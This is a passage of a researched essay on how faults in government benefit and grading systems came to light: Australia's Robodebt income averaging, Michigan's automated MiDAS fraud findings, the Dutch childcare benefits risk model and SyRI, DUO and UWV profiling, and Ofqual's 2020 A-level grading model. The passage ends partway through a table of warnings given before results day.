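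The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, received 241 complaints about the online system between November 2016 and January 2017. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, published his report in April. It gave the public good evidence of the fault. In five of his cases, the department had recalculated a debt after the claimant challenged it:

| Claimant | First demand | After recalculation |
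|---|---|---|
| Ms H | A$5,874.53 | A$0 |
| Mr S | A$3,777.43 | A$0 |
| Ms G | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 |
| Ms D | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 |
| Ms B | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 |

Together, these debts fell by 93%. They are weak evidence about the average debt because they came from people who had complained, but they show how large the rule's errors could be.

Glenn nevertheless concluded that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". Almost any calculation would be accurate by that standard, however poor the information. He asked whether the department had estimated how many debts were too high, and learned that it had not. He suggested that it test a sizeable sample, but most of his recommendations were for clearer letters, better phone support and more help with finding evidence.

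Glenn also rejected a figure of about 20% that critics had been using and the press had called an error rate. It was the share of people who received a first letter and turned out to owe nothing. Glenn was right that this wasn't an error rate, because the letter only asked people to explain a discrepancy. The important figure was the error rate among the other 80%, who did receive a debt, and nobody had published it.

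Glenn's report left out the question of whether averaging was legal, partly because officials deceived his office. The Department of Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice. It then sent the advice with a newer opinion that supported the scheme, and falsely said that Human Services had since adjusted the process. The Royal Commission also blamed Glenn for not seeking outside legal advice, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, and found that his report had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". Ministers and officials cited the report for the next two years whenever someone questioned the scheme.

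A second review had a similar outcome. In early 2019 a new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, drafted a section on the legal doubts, but removed it after Renée Leon, the head of Human Services, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain". In the published report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) welcomed "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations. Days before publication, government lawyers had sent Leon draft advice that a claimant challenging averaging in court had good prospects of winning.

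### Rulings that nobody published

Claimants could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members can replace an official's decision with their own. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove that a claimant owed a debt. Kyrou (2024) recounts in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that Carney had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to answer specific legal questions. The department did not attend, and its written submission did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney ordered the department to use its powers to get the pay records and recalculate the debt from actual fortnightly pay.

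The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge the ruling. An appeal would also have risked publicity, because the tribunal usually published decisions from its second tier, where appeals went, but did not publish those from its first tier, where Carney sat. In May 2018 one of the department's lawyers advised against appealing another ruling because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

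Between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances. The department treated this disagreement as permission to continue. It did not tell tribunal members in later cases about the rulings it had lost, or that it had not appealed them, so each new claimant had to argue the point from the beginning.

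Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's appeals branch, told the Royal Commission that she had not read Carney's ruling. She said her staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The number of decisions is not a fair excuse, because the department had a document summarising the tribunal's Robodebt cases, which Bundy sent to the chief counsel in April 2017.

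Lawyers outside the department had also identified the problem. Peter Hanks, a barrister, criticised the scheme at a conference in July 2017, and the head of the department received a summary of his talk that evening. An article Carney published in April 2018 prompted officials at Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm sent a draft in August 2018, but the official responsible did not have it finalised or pass it to the minister.

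### The Masterton and Amato cases

Victoria Legal Aid, which provides free legal help, finally took the question of averaging to the Federal Court. The first client it represented there, Madeleine Masterton, filed her case on 4 February 2019. The department recalculated her debt five days later. The Royal Commission concluded that the government was trying to avoid a judgment on averaging.

The second client, Deanna Amato, learned of her alleged debt in January 2019, when the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87 (Carney 2019). Centrelink had sent its letters to an old address. The agency claimed that she owed A$2,754 from her time as a student in 2012. In September, three months after she sued, the department reduced the debt to A$1.48, according to a news report held in the AI Incident Database.

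Most people would have dropped the case at that point, but Amato continued. That same month the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging did not comply with the law. The government stopped relying on averages alone on 19 November. A week later, shortly before the scheduled hearing, it agreed to court orders stating that Amato's debt was unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the government also conceded the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund. The court reasoned that the department had no evidence that the average matched what Amato had earned in any fortnight.

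### Refunds, settlements and findings of corruption

The scheme had taken more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In 2020 the government promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts that relied on averaging. It also settled a class action that November for A$112 million in compensation, on top of the refunds. Claimants later reopened the case, relying on evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered about what officials knew. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

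The government had budgeted for the scheme to save A$4.77 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22. The Royal Commission estimated that it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and unwind, a net loss of A$565 million. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt demands, and its head, Catherine Holmes, was confident that there had been other such deaths.

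Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. It found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four of corruption, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services until 2017. Holmes had concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet submission was misleading and kept silent. The two findings on Campbell do not necessarily conflict, because the commission had to apply a statutory definition of corruption.

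### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had earlier made a similar mistake, with the harsher accusation of fraud. In October 2013 it began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which compared claimants' statements with employers' records. If the two did not match, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often only to her account on the agency's website, with questions about whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had thought she was entitled to benefits. If she did not answer within ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud, in many cases without any staff review. Certain answers could lead to the same result.

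Many of these people had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked their accounts. Some of the mismatches were also artificial. Employers reported pay by the quarter while claimants reported it by the week, and the software could spread a quarter's pay evenly across its weeks, much as Robodebt did. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost her job, the software could divide that by 13 weeks, making it look as though she had earned $500 a week while claiming benefits.

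Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch nor an unanswered message is good evidence of it. The agency could demand the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $3,000 could become a debt of $15,000 before interest. It collected these debts by seizing wages and tax refunds.

Lawyers for unemployed workers were among the first to see a pattern, because many of their clients faced the same kind of accusation. In April 2015 several claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued the agency in federal court, and that summer the reporter Ryan Felton described the system in the *Detroit Metro Times*. Later that year the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings. The state's Auditor General published critical audits in 2016, and Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, pressed for a review of past cases.

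The agency then reviewed its own findings. The widely reported error rate of 93% comes from the first results, in December 2016, when it had checked 22,427 automatic findings and concluded that 20,965 did not involve fraud. The full review, which it finished in 2017, gave a somewhat lower rate:

| | Fraud findings reviewed | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, results to December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
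| Automatic, full review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, full review | 22,589 | 44% |

The denominator in each row is the number of people accused, not the number who claimed benefits, so the positive predictive value of an automatic accusation was about 15%. Accusations that involved staff were wrong far less often, but a 44% error rate is still terrible for accusations of fraud. Some people whose fraud findings the agency overturned may still have been overpaid by mistake, since dropping a fraud finding does not settle whether a claimant was entitled to every payment.

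The federal suit ended in 2017 with an agreement that restricted automated fraud findings, and by that August the state had refunded about $21 million. Claimants seeking compensation for the harm had filed a separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in September 2015. The state argued that they had missed a six-month deadline that began with its letters accusing them of fraud. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six months began only when the state took their money, and in 2022 it ruled that they could seek damages under the state constitution. The state settled for $20 million that October.

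### Simple rules and separate appeals

Both systems used simple rules. Robodebt treated annual pay as if people had earned it evenly over the year, and MiDAS treated it as fraud when records didn't match and the claimant didn't respond. People who have done casual work can see the flaw in Robodebt's rule once someone explains it.

Officials often did not explain the averaging rule to claimants. Mr S, one of Glenn's cases, was a security guard whose shifts varied from week to week. The website asked him to confirm his annual income, and he did so because the figure was correct. He didn't know that the department would average it, and he received a debt of A$3,777. A plain description of the rule in the first letter would have helped him. The scheme was opaque to claimants only because the department had not explained a rule that was easy to describe. Claimants' lawyers and Carney understood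 the rule well enough to say in 2017 why it was unlawful, but the government continued the scheme.

Appeals helped the people who made them but also hid how common the errors were. Suppose an agency wrongly bills 100,000 people, 2,000 of them appeal, and all 2,000 win. The agency can truthfully report that it has corrected 2% of its bills, and can treat the other 98,000 as correct because nobody disputed them. Both systems made people especially likely not to respond, because they sent messages to old addresses or to accounts people had neglected. In Australia's 2015 pilot, about 60% of the people the department tried to contact did not respond.

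An agency can also end a strong case by giving the claimant what she wants. Once she has found her payslips and the debt is gone, she has little reason to spend another year in court to help strangers. Amato was unusual in continuing her case over A$1.48. Checking a random sample of debts would have made the fault far easier to see. Glenn suggested this in 2017, and the department had more or less done it in 2014. Michigan's error rate became public only because the agency reviewed thousands of findings together, including those that nobody had appealed.

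When a federal judge approved the first Australian settlement, he wrote that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions, or by appealing them so that a court could decide the question (quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, 2024). Australia has since replaced the tribunal. The new tribunal's president must publish decisions that reach significant legal conclusions and must tell ministers about systemic problems. The new tribunal also has a senior panel whose rulings other members have to consider. Kyrou thinks these powers would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017, though he concedes that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle.

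The new rules do not oblige an agency to change its other decisions when it loses a case. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on another method that the Department of Social Services used to divide people's income between fortnights. Two months later the department announced that it would review the affected debts under its own reading of the law.

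## Lawyers, reporters and parliament: Dutch childcare benefits and SyRI

Australians who appealed against Robodebt often won, even though the government kept the averaging rule. Dutch parents who had to repay their childcare benefits were less successful in court, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the repayment rule until October 2019. The tax office, which runs the scheme, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

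Officials and judges could do most of the damage in the childcare benefits case without an algorithm, though the affair is often described as an algorithm scandal. The tax office did use a risk model that scored foreign applicants as riskier, which was unlawful, but the evidence about the model came out later than the evidence about the rest of what happened.

### Three parts of one scandal

Dutch parents who work or study can claim between a third and 96% of their childcare costs, with a higher share for lower incomes. The tax office pays in advance and checks later, so a mistake can leave a parent with a large debt. Poorer parents have the most to repay.

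The first part of the scandal was a series of group investigations. In 2013, after the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed Dutch benefits using fake addresses, the tax office set up a team called CAF to pursue people who organised fraud, such as the owners of childminding agencies. According to the parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020), officials stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents, sometimes without warning and before investigating any parent individually. They were also under financial pressure, because the benefits department received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup it every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits.

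The all-or-nothing rule made small mistakes ruinous. In an invented example, a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 90% of it, or €10,800. The parents should pay the other €1,200 but pay only €1,000. If the tax office reduced the benefit in proportion, it would cover 90% of the €11,800 the childcare provider received, and the parents would owe €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they owe the whole €10,800.

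Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that if the tax office had labelled parents as fraudsters, it needed only a debt above €3,000 to assume intent or gross negligence. Parents with that second label could not get a personal repayment plan. The family in the example would have had to pay €450 a month for two years.

The tax office also used a risk classification model to score individual applications. It maintains that it did not use the model to choose targets for group investigations, though its staff sometimes looked up the scores of parents already under suspicion. If that is right, the model had little to do with the cases that made the scandal famous.

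### How the model selected applications

Most of what is known about the model comes from *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published in July 2020. The tax office had used the model since 2013. It trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications to produce a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare.

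Each month the software scored every new or changed application from 0 to 1, and staff checked the 100 with the highest scores by hand. In another account, the tax office said staff checked more or less everything above 0.8 and then the highest scores below that. A check could delay the family's payments and often required the parents to send in proof. The employee doing the check could not see which indicators had raised the score.

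One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which made a difference of nine points on the May 2018 scorecard. That was not enough by itself to put an application at the top of the list, but it made a check more likely for applicants without Dutch citizenship who also scored on other indicators.

Citizenship was a poor indicator of whether someone was entitled to the benefit. A French mother registered with a Dutch municipality could claim it, and so could a Ghanaian father with a valid residence permit, if they met the other conditions. The model gave both the same points as a foreigner with no right to live in the country. The authority concluded that because the tax office could also have used residence status, relying on citizenship alone was unlawful and discriminatory.

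It did not find enough evidence to call this racial discrimination. Amnesty International did call it racial profiling, arguing that nationality is part of what defines an ethnic group. The nationality indicator fits that description badly, because the model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, even if they had a second nationality. A Dutch citizen of Turkish descent got no extra points from it. Other indicators could still have disadvantaged her, but the scorecard is not enough to tell whether they did. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax office's checks using national statistics on people's origins, and found that the checks had fallen disproportionately on parents of foreign origin.

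The model seems unlikely to have selected more than a minority of the victims of the wider scandal. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. If staff checked 100 applications a month, they checked about 3,100 of the model's selections during the 31 months for which the authority could confirm the citizenship indicator (March 2016 to September 2018). The number would be higher if staff really checked every application above 0.8.

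### The Eindhoven parents

In 2014 the tax office stopped the benefits of several hundred parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took on their cases. From these cases she could see, as a single parent could not, that the tax office had treated all the parents the same way without showing that any one of them had done something wrong. In March 2017 the highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled that the tax office had broken the law by stopping the payments.

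Within days, Sandra Palmen, a senior legal specialist at the tax office, wrote a memo about the Eindhoven case at her managers' request. She concluded that the office had acted culpably and advised it to compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow the advice. The government later accepted that following it could have spared about 300 parents a great deal of suffering.

The National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 that the tax office had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families. His report was the first solid public evidence of the fault, but ministers treated the Eindhoven case as isolated. Menno Snel, who became state secretary for finance that October, told the parliamentary inquiry that he had begun to doubt this only in March 2019.

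In the meantime, MPs and reporters continued to pursue the case. Pieter Omtzigt, an MP from one of the governing parties, and Renske Leijten, an opposition MP, repeatedly questioned the government about it. From 2018 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated it together. Reporters and MPs helped each other, since MPs can demand answers from ministers that reporters can then check. In November 2019 an official advisory committee described the tax office's treatment of the parents as institutionally biased, and in March 2020 it reported that the problems went far beyond Eindhoven.

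Palmen's memo stayed secret until 20 October 2020, when the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2020), by then Snel's successor, sent it to parliament after Omtzigt had asked for it. Parliament got only part of the memo that day and the full text on 4 December, according to *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021), a letter accompanying a later investigation of what had happened to the memo. Government auditors had seen it earlier, but the advisory committee and the parliamentary inquiry had not. The Directoraat-Generaal Belastingdienst, the tax office's head directorate, explained that the memo fell outside what the inquiry had asked for and outside a freedom of information request of November 2019.

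The memo is good evidence that part of this fault was known but concealed. The tax office's own specialist had given it an accurate diagnosis five months before the Ombudsman reported, but the public did not see it for three and a half years. The memo concerned the group investigation, though, and does not show that anyone had noticed a problem with the risk model.

### When the model's role emerged

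The three parts of the scandal came out at different speeds:

| | Early signal | Public proof | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group investigations | 2014: Eindhoven parents lose their benefits | August 2017: Ombudsman's report | November 2019: government decides on compensation |
| All-or-nothing rule | August 2013: officials warn that full repayment is harsh | October 2019: Council of State abandons the rule | 2019: government decides to reduce benefits proportionately |
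| Risk model | April 2017: tip to the data protection authority | July 2020: authority's report | July 2020: state secretary accepts the findings |

The middle row fits awkwardly, because the all-or-nothing rule was never hidden. Parents learned of it when they got the bill, and judges discussed it in their rulings. In 2019 the court changed its view of whether the law required the rule.

The first signal came before the Ombudsman's report, although proof of the model's fault came last. In 2016 the Eindhoven agency discovered that the tax office was listing parents' second nationalities in an Excel file, Nextens reports. A nursery in Almere also complained after half its parents lost their benefits. Almost all of those parents were of foreign descent. In April 2017 the data protection authority received a tip about the Excel files from someone who also suspected that the tax office used nationality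 to decide whom to check. A similar tip followed in July.

The authority asked the tax office, which replied by letter that same month that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Both statements were false. The head of the benefits department admitted in April 2019 that the letter had been wrong or incomplete. In January 2020, the benefits system still held second nationalities for 110,000 Dutch citizens, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare benefit.

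The Ombudsman missed a chance as well. He began an investigation into the tax office's risk profiles in February 2018 but dropped it that December.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, finally found the fault by using its legal power to demand documents. In 2019 and 2020 its inspectors visited the tax office twice, questioned staff, looked at the computer systems and obtained eight scorecards. The scorecards listed the citizenship indicator, so the inspectors could find it without statistical analysis. They also did not need to know how often the model was wrong, and the authority did not base its findings on error rates. Reporters later obtained a Rotterdam welfare model, including much more of its inner workings than the inspectors had obtained from the tax office.

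The records still had gaps. The tax office had not documented the model's training before March 2016, so the authority could not confirm the office's statement that the indicator dated from 2013. An employee, citing privacy rules, had deleted the results of searches that counted applications by nationality, though one set survived in a colleague's files. In another search, staff had responded to a fraud signal about 120 to 150 Ghanaians by retrieving the details of all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. In their summary of the case, they noted no link between nationality and abuse.

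The tax office dropped the indicator in October 2018, almost two years before the authority published its findings, because routine retraining had shown that citizenship no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. The reason was unrelated to discrimination, and the office would presumably have kept the indicator if it had still improved the predictions.

The parliamentary inquiry of 2020 brought down the cabinet but did little to make the model better known. Its remit excluded risk profiles that used nationality, partly because the data protection authority had already investigated them, and its report has only a few sentences about the model.

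Amnesty's report of October 2021 made the model known internationally. The report called the model an "underreported aspect" of the scandal, but drew mainly on the authority's investigation and on parliamentary papers. The government replied to Amnesty that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. This is a weak defence, since anyone who is not a Dutch citizen has another nationality or none. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) had already endorsed the authority's conclusions when sending them to parliament in July 2020. Computable reports that in December 2021 the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the misuse of nationality data as a whole, not just for the model.

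### SyRI: a ruling without an error rate

Five months before the authority published its report, a court in The Hague had stopped another Dutch system without any evidence that its results were wrong. SyRI (System Risk Indication) linked records from different government bodies to look for possible fraud involving benefits, taxes and labour law. Parliament had passed a legal basis for it that took effect in 2014.

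A group of agencies, such as a city council, the tax office and the benefits agency UWV, would ask the social affairs minister to run SyRI on a particular area. The law allowed them to combine 17 categories of data, including people's work, property, debts, education, benefits and fines. An intermediary organisation replaced the names with codes, merged the files and compared them with a risk model. It sent the matches to the labour inspectorate, which restored the identities, analysed the cases further and decided whom to report to the agencies as worth investigating. The government could keep these risk reports for two years and did not tell the people concerned.

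In 2018, the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists sued the state over SyRI. Its co-plaintiffs were several privacy and patients' groups, a national council of benefit claimants, and the writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari. The trade union federation FNV joined the case. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief criticising SyRI.

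The claimants could not show that SyRI had flagged the wrong people, because the government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators. It argued that fraudsters would adapt if they knew what the system looked for. The claimants suspected that SyRI was a self-learning system that searched data for patterns, but the state described much simpler software that compared files against fixed indicators.

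On 5 February 2020 the court ruled for the claimants under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that a government may use new technology to fight fraud. But any interference with private life must be proportionate, and they held that the SyRI law failed to strike a fair balance. The law had too few safeguards for a system that could combine so much data, and it made SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

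The secrecy counted against the state because the judges could not check its description of the technology. They also noted that agencies had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, which could mean that it discriminated against poorer people or people from immigrant families. The state said it had dealt with this risk, but the judges could not tell whether that was true without seeing the indicators. The court ruled that the law allowing SyRI had no binding force, and the government did not appeal.

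Wisconsin's Supreme Court had reached nearly the opposite result in the Loomis case, letting judges keep using COMPAS even though its formula was secret. The legal questions differed, since Loomis was challenging his own sentence and the Dutch claimants were challenging a law. Still, the Dutch court made the state bear the consequences of secrecy, which the Wisconsin court had left to the defendant.

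A ruling of this kind can come early, before there is outcome data and before thousands of people have been falsely accused. But SyRI's accuracy was never tested in court, and the ruling did not reveal the model. The best public evidence on how well it worked came from the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, which reported in June 2019 that SyRI had not yet led to the detection of any fraud. That suggests SyRI was useless, but is little help in judging whether it was biased.

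### Students and the distance to their parents

Dutch students who lived away from home used to get a larger grant than those who lived with their parents, and some lied about where they lived. The student-finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to choose whom to check. It counted students as riskier if they were younger, were in vocational education, or had an address close to their parents' home. Inspectors could then visit the address and question neighbours. DUO made students it judged to be cheating repay the money, and could also fine them.

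DUO's profile did not include nationality or ethnicity, so an inspector looking for a forbidden indicator, as in the childcare case, would have found none. In June 2023 the investigative group Investico, the broadcaster NOS and a higher education news agency reported that almost all of the accused students whom lawyers had represented came from migrant families, a pattern the lawyers had noticed themselves. These clients were not a representative sample of the students DUO had checked, but the disparity was too large to ignore.

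The education ministry commissioned an investigation, and in March 2024 the minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised for indirect discrimination. Statistics Netherlands later supplied figures on students' backgrounds, which DUO did not hold, and these confirmed that the profile had disproportionately selected students with a non-European background. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. The government acknowledged the fault much faster than it had for the childcare parents, probably partly because of that earlier scandal.

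### Surnames and fines at UWV

In June 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which the government had set up four years earlier, published its final report. One of its ten recommendations was "ending the profiling of citizens", according to NL Times' *State commission* (2026). That wording covers profiling with or without algorithms, and the commission found discrimination in laws and working methods as well as in systems.

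Four months later, a case emerged in which the working methods seem to have mattered more. UWV pays benefits to people who are unemployed or unable to work, and it has a fraud unit of about 600 people. In October 2026 the newspaper *AD* and the current affairs programme EenVandaag revealed an internal analysis that UWV's board had held since December. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, gives its main results. The analysts had sorted 1,682 case files by whether the person had a Dutch surname:

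| Region | Non-Dutch surnames: share of people in the files | Share of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Alkmaar, Amsterdam and Utrecht | 44% | 74% |
| Southern district | 36% | 71% |

If each file concerns one person, people with non-Dutch surnames got 3.6 times as many fines per head as the others in the first region and 4.4 times as many in the south. They also paid 98% of the total amount of fines in the south, though the analysts had fewer files from there.

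These large differences do not prove discrimination. The analysis did not establish whether the two groups had broken the rules equally often or equally seriously, and surnames are a crude guide to origin. EenVandaag's *Racisme en discriminatie bij afdeling handhaving UWV* (2026) notes that exactly which files the analysts compared is unknown. Dagblad010's *Vijlbrief* (2026) reports that UWV considers the data and method "insufficiently suitable" for drawing conclusions. The analysts had recommended a follow-up study to settle the question, but UWV had not carried it out.

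None of the reports mentions an algorithm that chose these files or set the fines. UWV had previously used nationality in a risk model, however. *Nationaliteit in de Sociale Zekerheid*, by the government's audit service (Auditdienst Rijk, 2025), reports that the discovery of this helped to prompt a review of such data across the social security system in 2020. UWV was also still using one automated risk scan for enforcement when the auditors finished their work. Software may therefore have picked some of the people in the files. But a selection model affects who gets investigated, and the disparity in the table arose among people who already had a file, so the model could have caused it only indirectly, for example by picking out more serious cases in one group than in the other.

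The other evidence points to staff. More than ten current and former employees described racist remarks or unequal treatment, and a former personnel officer said departing colleagues had told her that the unit scrutinised people with foreign names more closely. A 2015 work instruction for detecting fake employment contracts listed the applicant's country of origin as a possible risk characteristic. UWV says staff never used this criterion and that it was scrapped in 2020, but the line remained legible under a thin strike-through until 2026. *AD* reported that when a court asked about the document, UWV denied using risk characteristics at all. Ayhan Kara, a lawyer defending six people against UWV, obtained the uncensored version and gave it to the reporters.

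Mariëtte Patijn, an opposition MP, said the revelations reminded her of the childcare scandal, except that this time UWV's "own people" were doing the selecting. An outside firm is due to finish a broader study by the end of 2026. UWV has refused to show reporters the study's terms, and EenVandaag's sources inside the agency expect it to deal mainly with differences between offices.

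## Warnings before results day: the 2020 UK exam grades

On 13 August 2020, school-leavers in England received A-level grades calculated by a statistical model. The government abandoned the model four days later. Statisticians, MPs and a parent had pointed out serious problems with it before any pupil in England received a result, although they had little more than a description of the method to work from.

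Pupils in England usually take A levels at 18, and universities make offers that depend on the grades. These run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams to slow the spread of coronavirus. Ofqual, the exams regulator, would have preferred to delay them or to hold some with pupils spaced apart. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told it to arrange calculated grades and to keep their distribution similar to earlier years. That ruled out using teachers' predictions unadjusted, because they tend to be too high.

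### From a ranking to a grade

For each subject, teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have got, and ranked the school's pupils from best to worst. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a technical report published on results day, explains that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades. The model used the ranking, not the predicted grade, for all but small classes.

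The model first worked out how many of each grade a school should get. It started with the share of the school's pupils who had reached that grade or better in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted this share if the new pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in their GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. A national table gave the chance that someone with particular GCSE results would reach each A-level grade, and Ofqual used it to make one forecast for the school's past pupils and another for its current ones. The predicted share of pupils at or above a grade was

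P = c + r × (q − p),

where c is the school's past share, q is the forecast for current pupils and p is the forecast for past pupils. The weight r is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results Ofqual could match, taking the lower of the past and current figures.

In Ofqual's own example, a school has 35 pupils in a subject, and 6.7% of earlier pupils earned an A*. The forecasts are 6.5% for the current pupils and 5.2% for the earlier ones, and r is 0.89, so P is 7.9%. That is 2.8 of the 35 pupils, so the top three in the ranking get an A*. The same calculation for the lower grades gives the pupil ranked 35th a U, whatever her teachers predicted, mainly because 4 of the 89 earlier pupils failed.

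Finally, the exam boards moved the grade boundaries to bring each subject's national results close to a forecast. This could change the grades of pupils near a boundary.

### A strong pupil at a school with no top grades

Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for a subject in which nobody there has earned an A* for three years. One of them, Maya, has GCSE results in the top tenth nationally, and the other 19 are much like their predecessors. (Maya and her school are invented, but the chances below come from Ofqual's example table.)

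A pupil in the top tenth has a 36% chance of an A*, while a middling pupil has less than a 1% chance. Having Maya in the class instead of another middling pupil therefore raises the forecast by about 0.36 of a pupil, or 1.8% of the class. With GCSE results for everyone, r is 1 and

P = 0 + 1 × 1.8% = 1.8%.

The top-ranked pupil got an A* only if P was equivalent to at least half a pupil, which is 2.5% of a class of 20. Maya would therefore get an A at best, unless the final national adjustment lifted her over the boundary. A bigger class would not help, because she would still add only 0.36 of a pupil. If an equally strong pupil joined her, the total would be about 0.7 of a pupil, and the one the teachers ranked first would get the A*.

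A forecast of no A*s will be right for most schools that have not had any recently. But the model could not give Maya an A*, even if her GCSE results and her teachers both suggested she would earn one. Ofqual had most pupils' GCSE results but used them only to forecast grades for groups.

### Why small classes gained

A school's past results are a poor guide to how a class of three will do, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for small classes. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total entry over the previous three years. For a school with the same entry every year, this is 1.5 times the class size. If the result was below 5, Ofqual used the teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, it blended them with the model's prediction, and above 15 it used the model alone. A school that entered three pupils every year therefore kept its teachers' grades, one that entered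 six got a mixture, and one that entered more than ten got only the model's grades.

Because teachers' grades were generous on average, pupils in small classes did well. In Latin, where 72% of schools had entries small enough to keep their teachers' grades, the share of pupils with an A or A* was 19.7 percentage points above the national forecast. In maths, where only 9% of schools did, it was 0.4 points above. Small classes are more common in private schools, and Ofqual's figures show the effect:

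| Share of grades at A or above | 2019 | 2020 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| State comprehensives | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academies (also state-funded) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| State selective schools | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Private schools gained the most in percentage points, but their rise relative to 2019 was about the same as that of comprehensives (11% and 10%). At grade C or above, comprehensives gained slightly more. Colleges, which tend to have large classes, fared worst, gaining almost nothing.

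Ofqual had expected small classes to gain. It considered lowering everyone else's grades to compensate, but decided this would be unfair to pupils in large classes. Before results day, it checked whether the model's errors were related to the sex, ethnicity or poverty of a school's pupils, and found only very small effects. But that check used test results produced without the special rule for small classes, so it could not show who would benefit from it.

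### What Ofqual's tests had shown

In April and May, Ofqual and the exam boards tested 11 versions of the model by using earlier years' data to predict the grades pupils had earned in 2019. The version they chose predicted the exact grade for 68% of pupils in history, 61% in maths, 50% in French and 27% in Italian. The average for all A levels, weighted by the number of pupils, was about 61%.

The report's summary gives a more flattering figure. In 51 of 55 subjects, the model was within one grade for more than 90% of pupils. That figure excludes schools with fewer than ten pupils in the subject, and a pupil can lose a university place over one grade.

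The tests also assumed perfect rankings. Ofqual ranked the 2019 pupils by their actual exam marks, but teachers in 2020 had to rank their pupils without exam marks. The model would probably have been less accurate with teachers' rankings, although the rule for small classes, which the tests left out, may have made up for some of the difference.

Ofqual answered that ordinary exams are not very accurate either. Its earlier research had measured how often examiners' marking leads to the grade the senior examiner would have given, and the range across subjects was similar. The comparison is fair for averages, but a marking error is at least a mistake about the pupil's own work, and she can ask for a review.

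Ofqual published these results on 13 August, the same day that pupils got their grades.

### The warnings

The warnings reached Ofqual or ministers over about four months:

| 2020 | Who or what | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Royal Statistical Society | Teachers' rankings are uncertain and schools' results vary from year to year | Ofqual kept both at the centre of the model |
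| Early July | Jon Coles, a former senior education official | The model would be about 75% accurate at best | Ministers discussed the concerns with Ofqual and kept the model |
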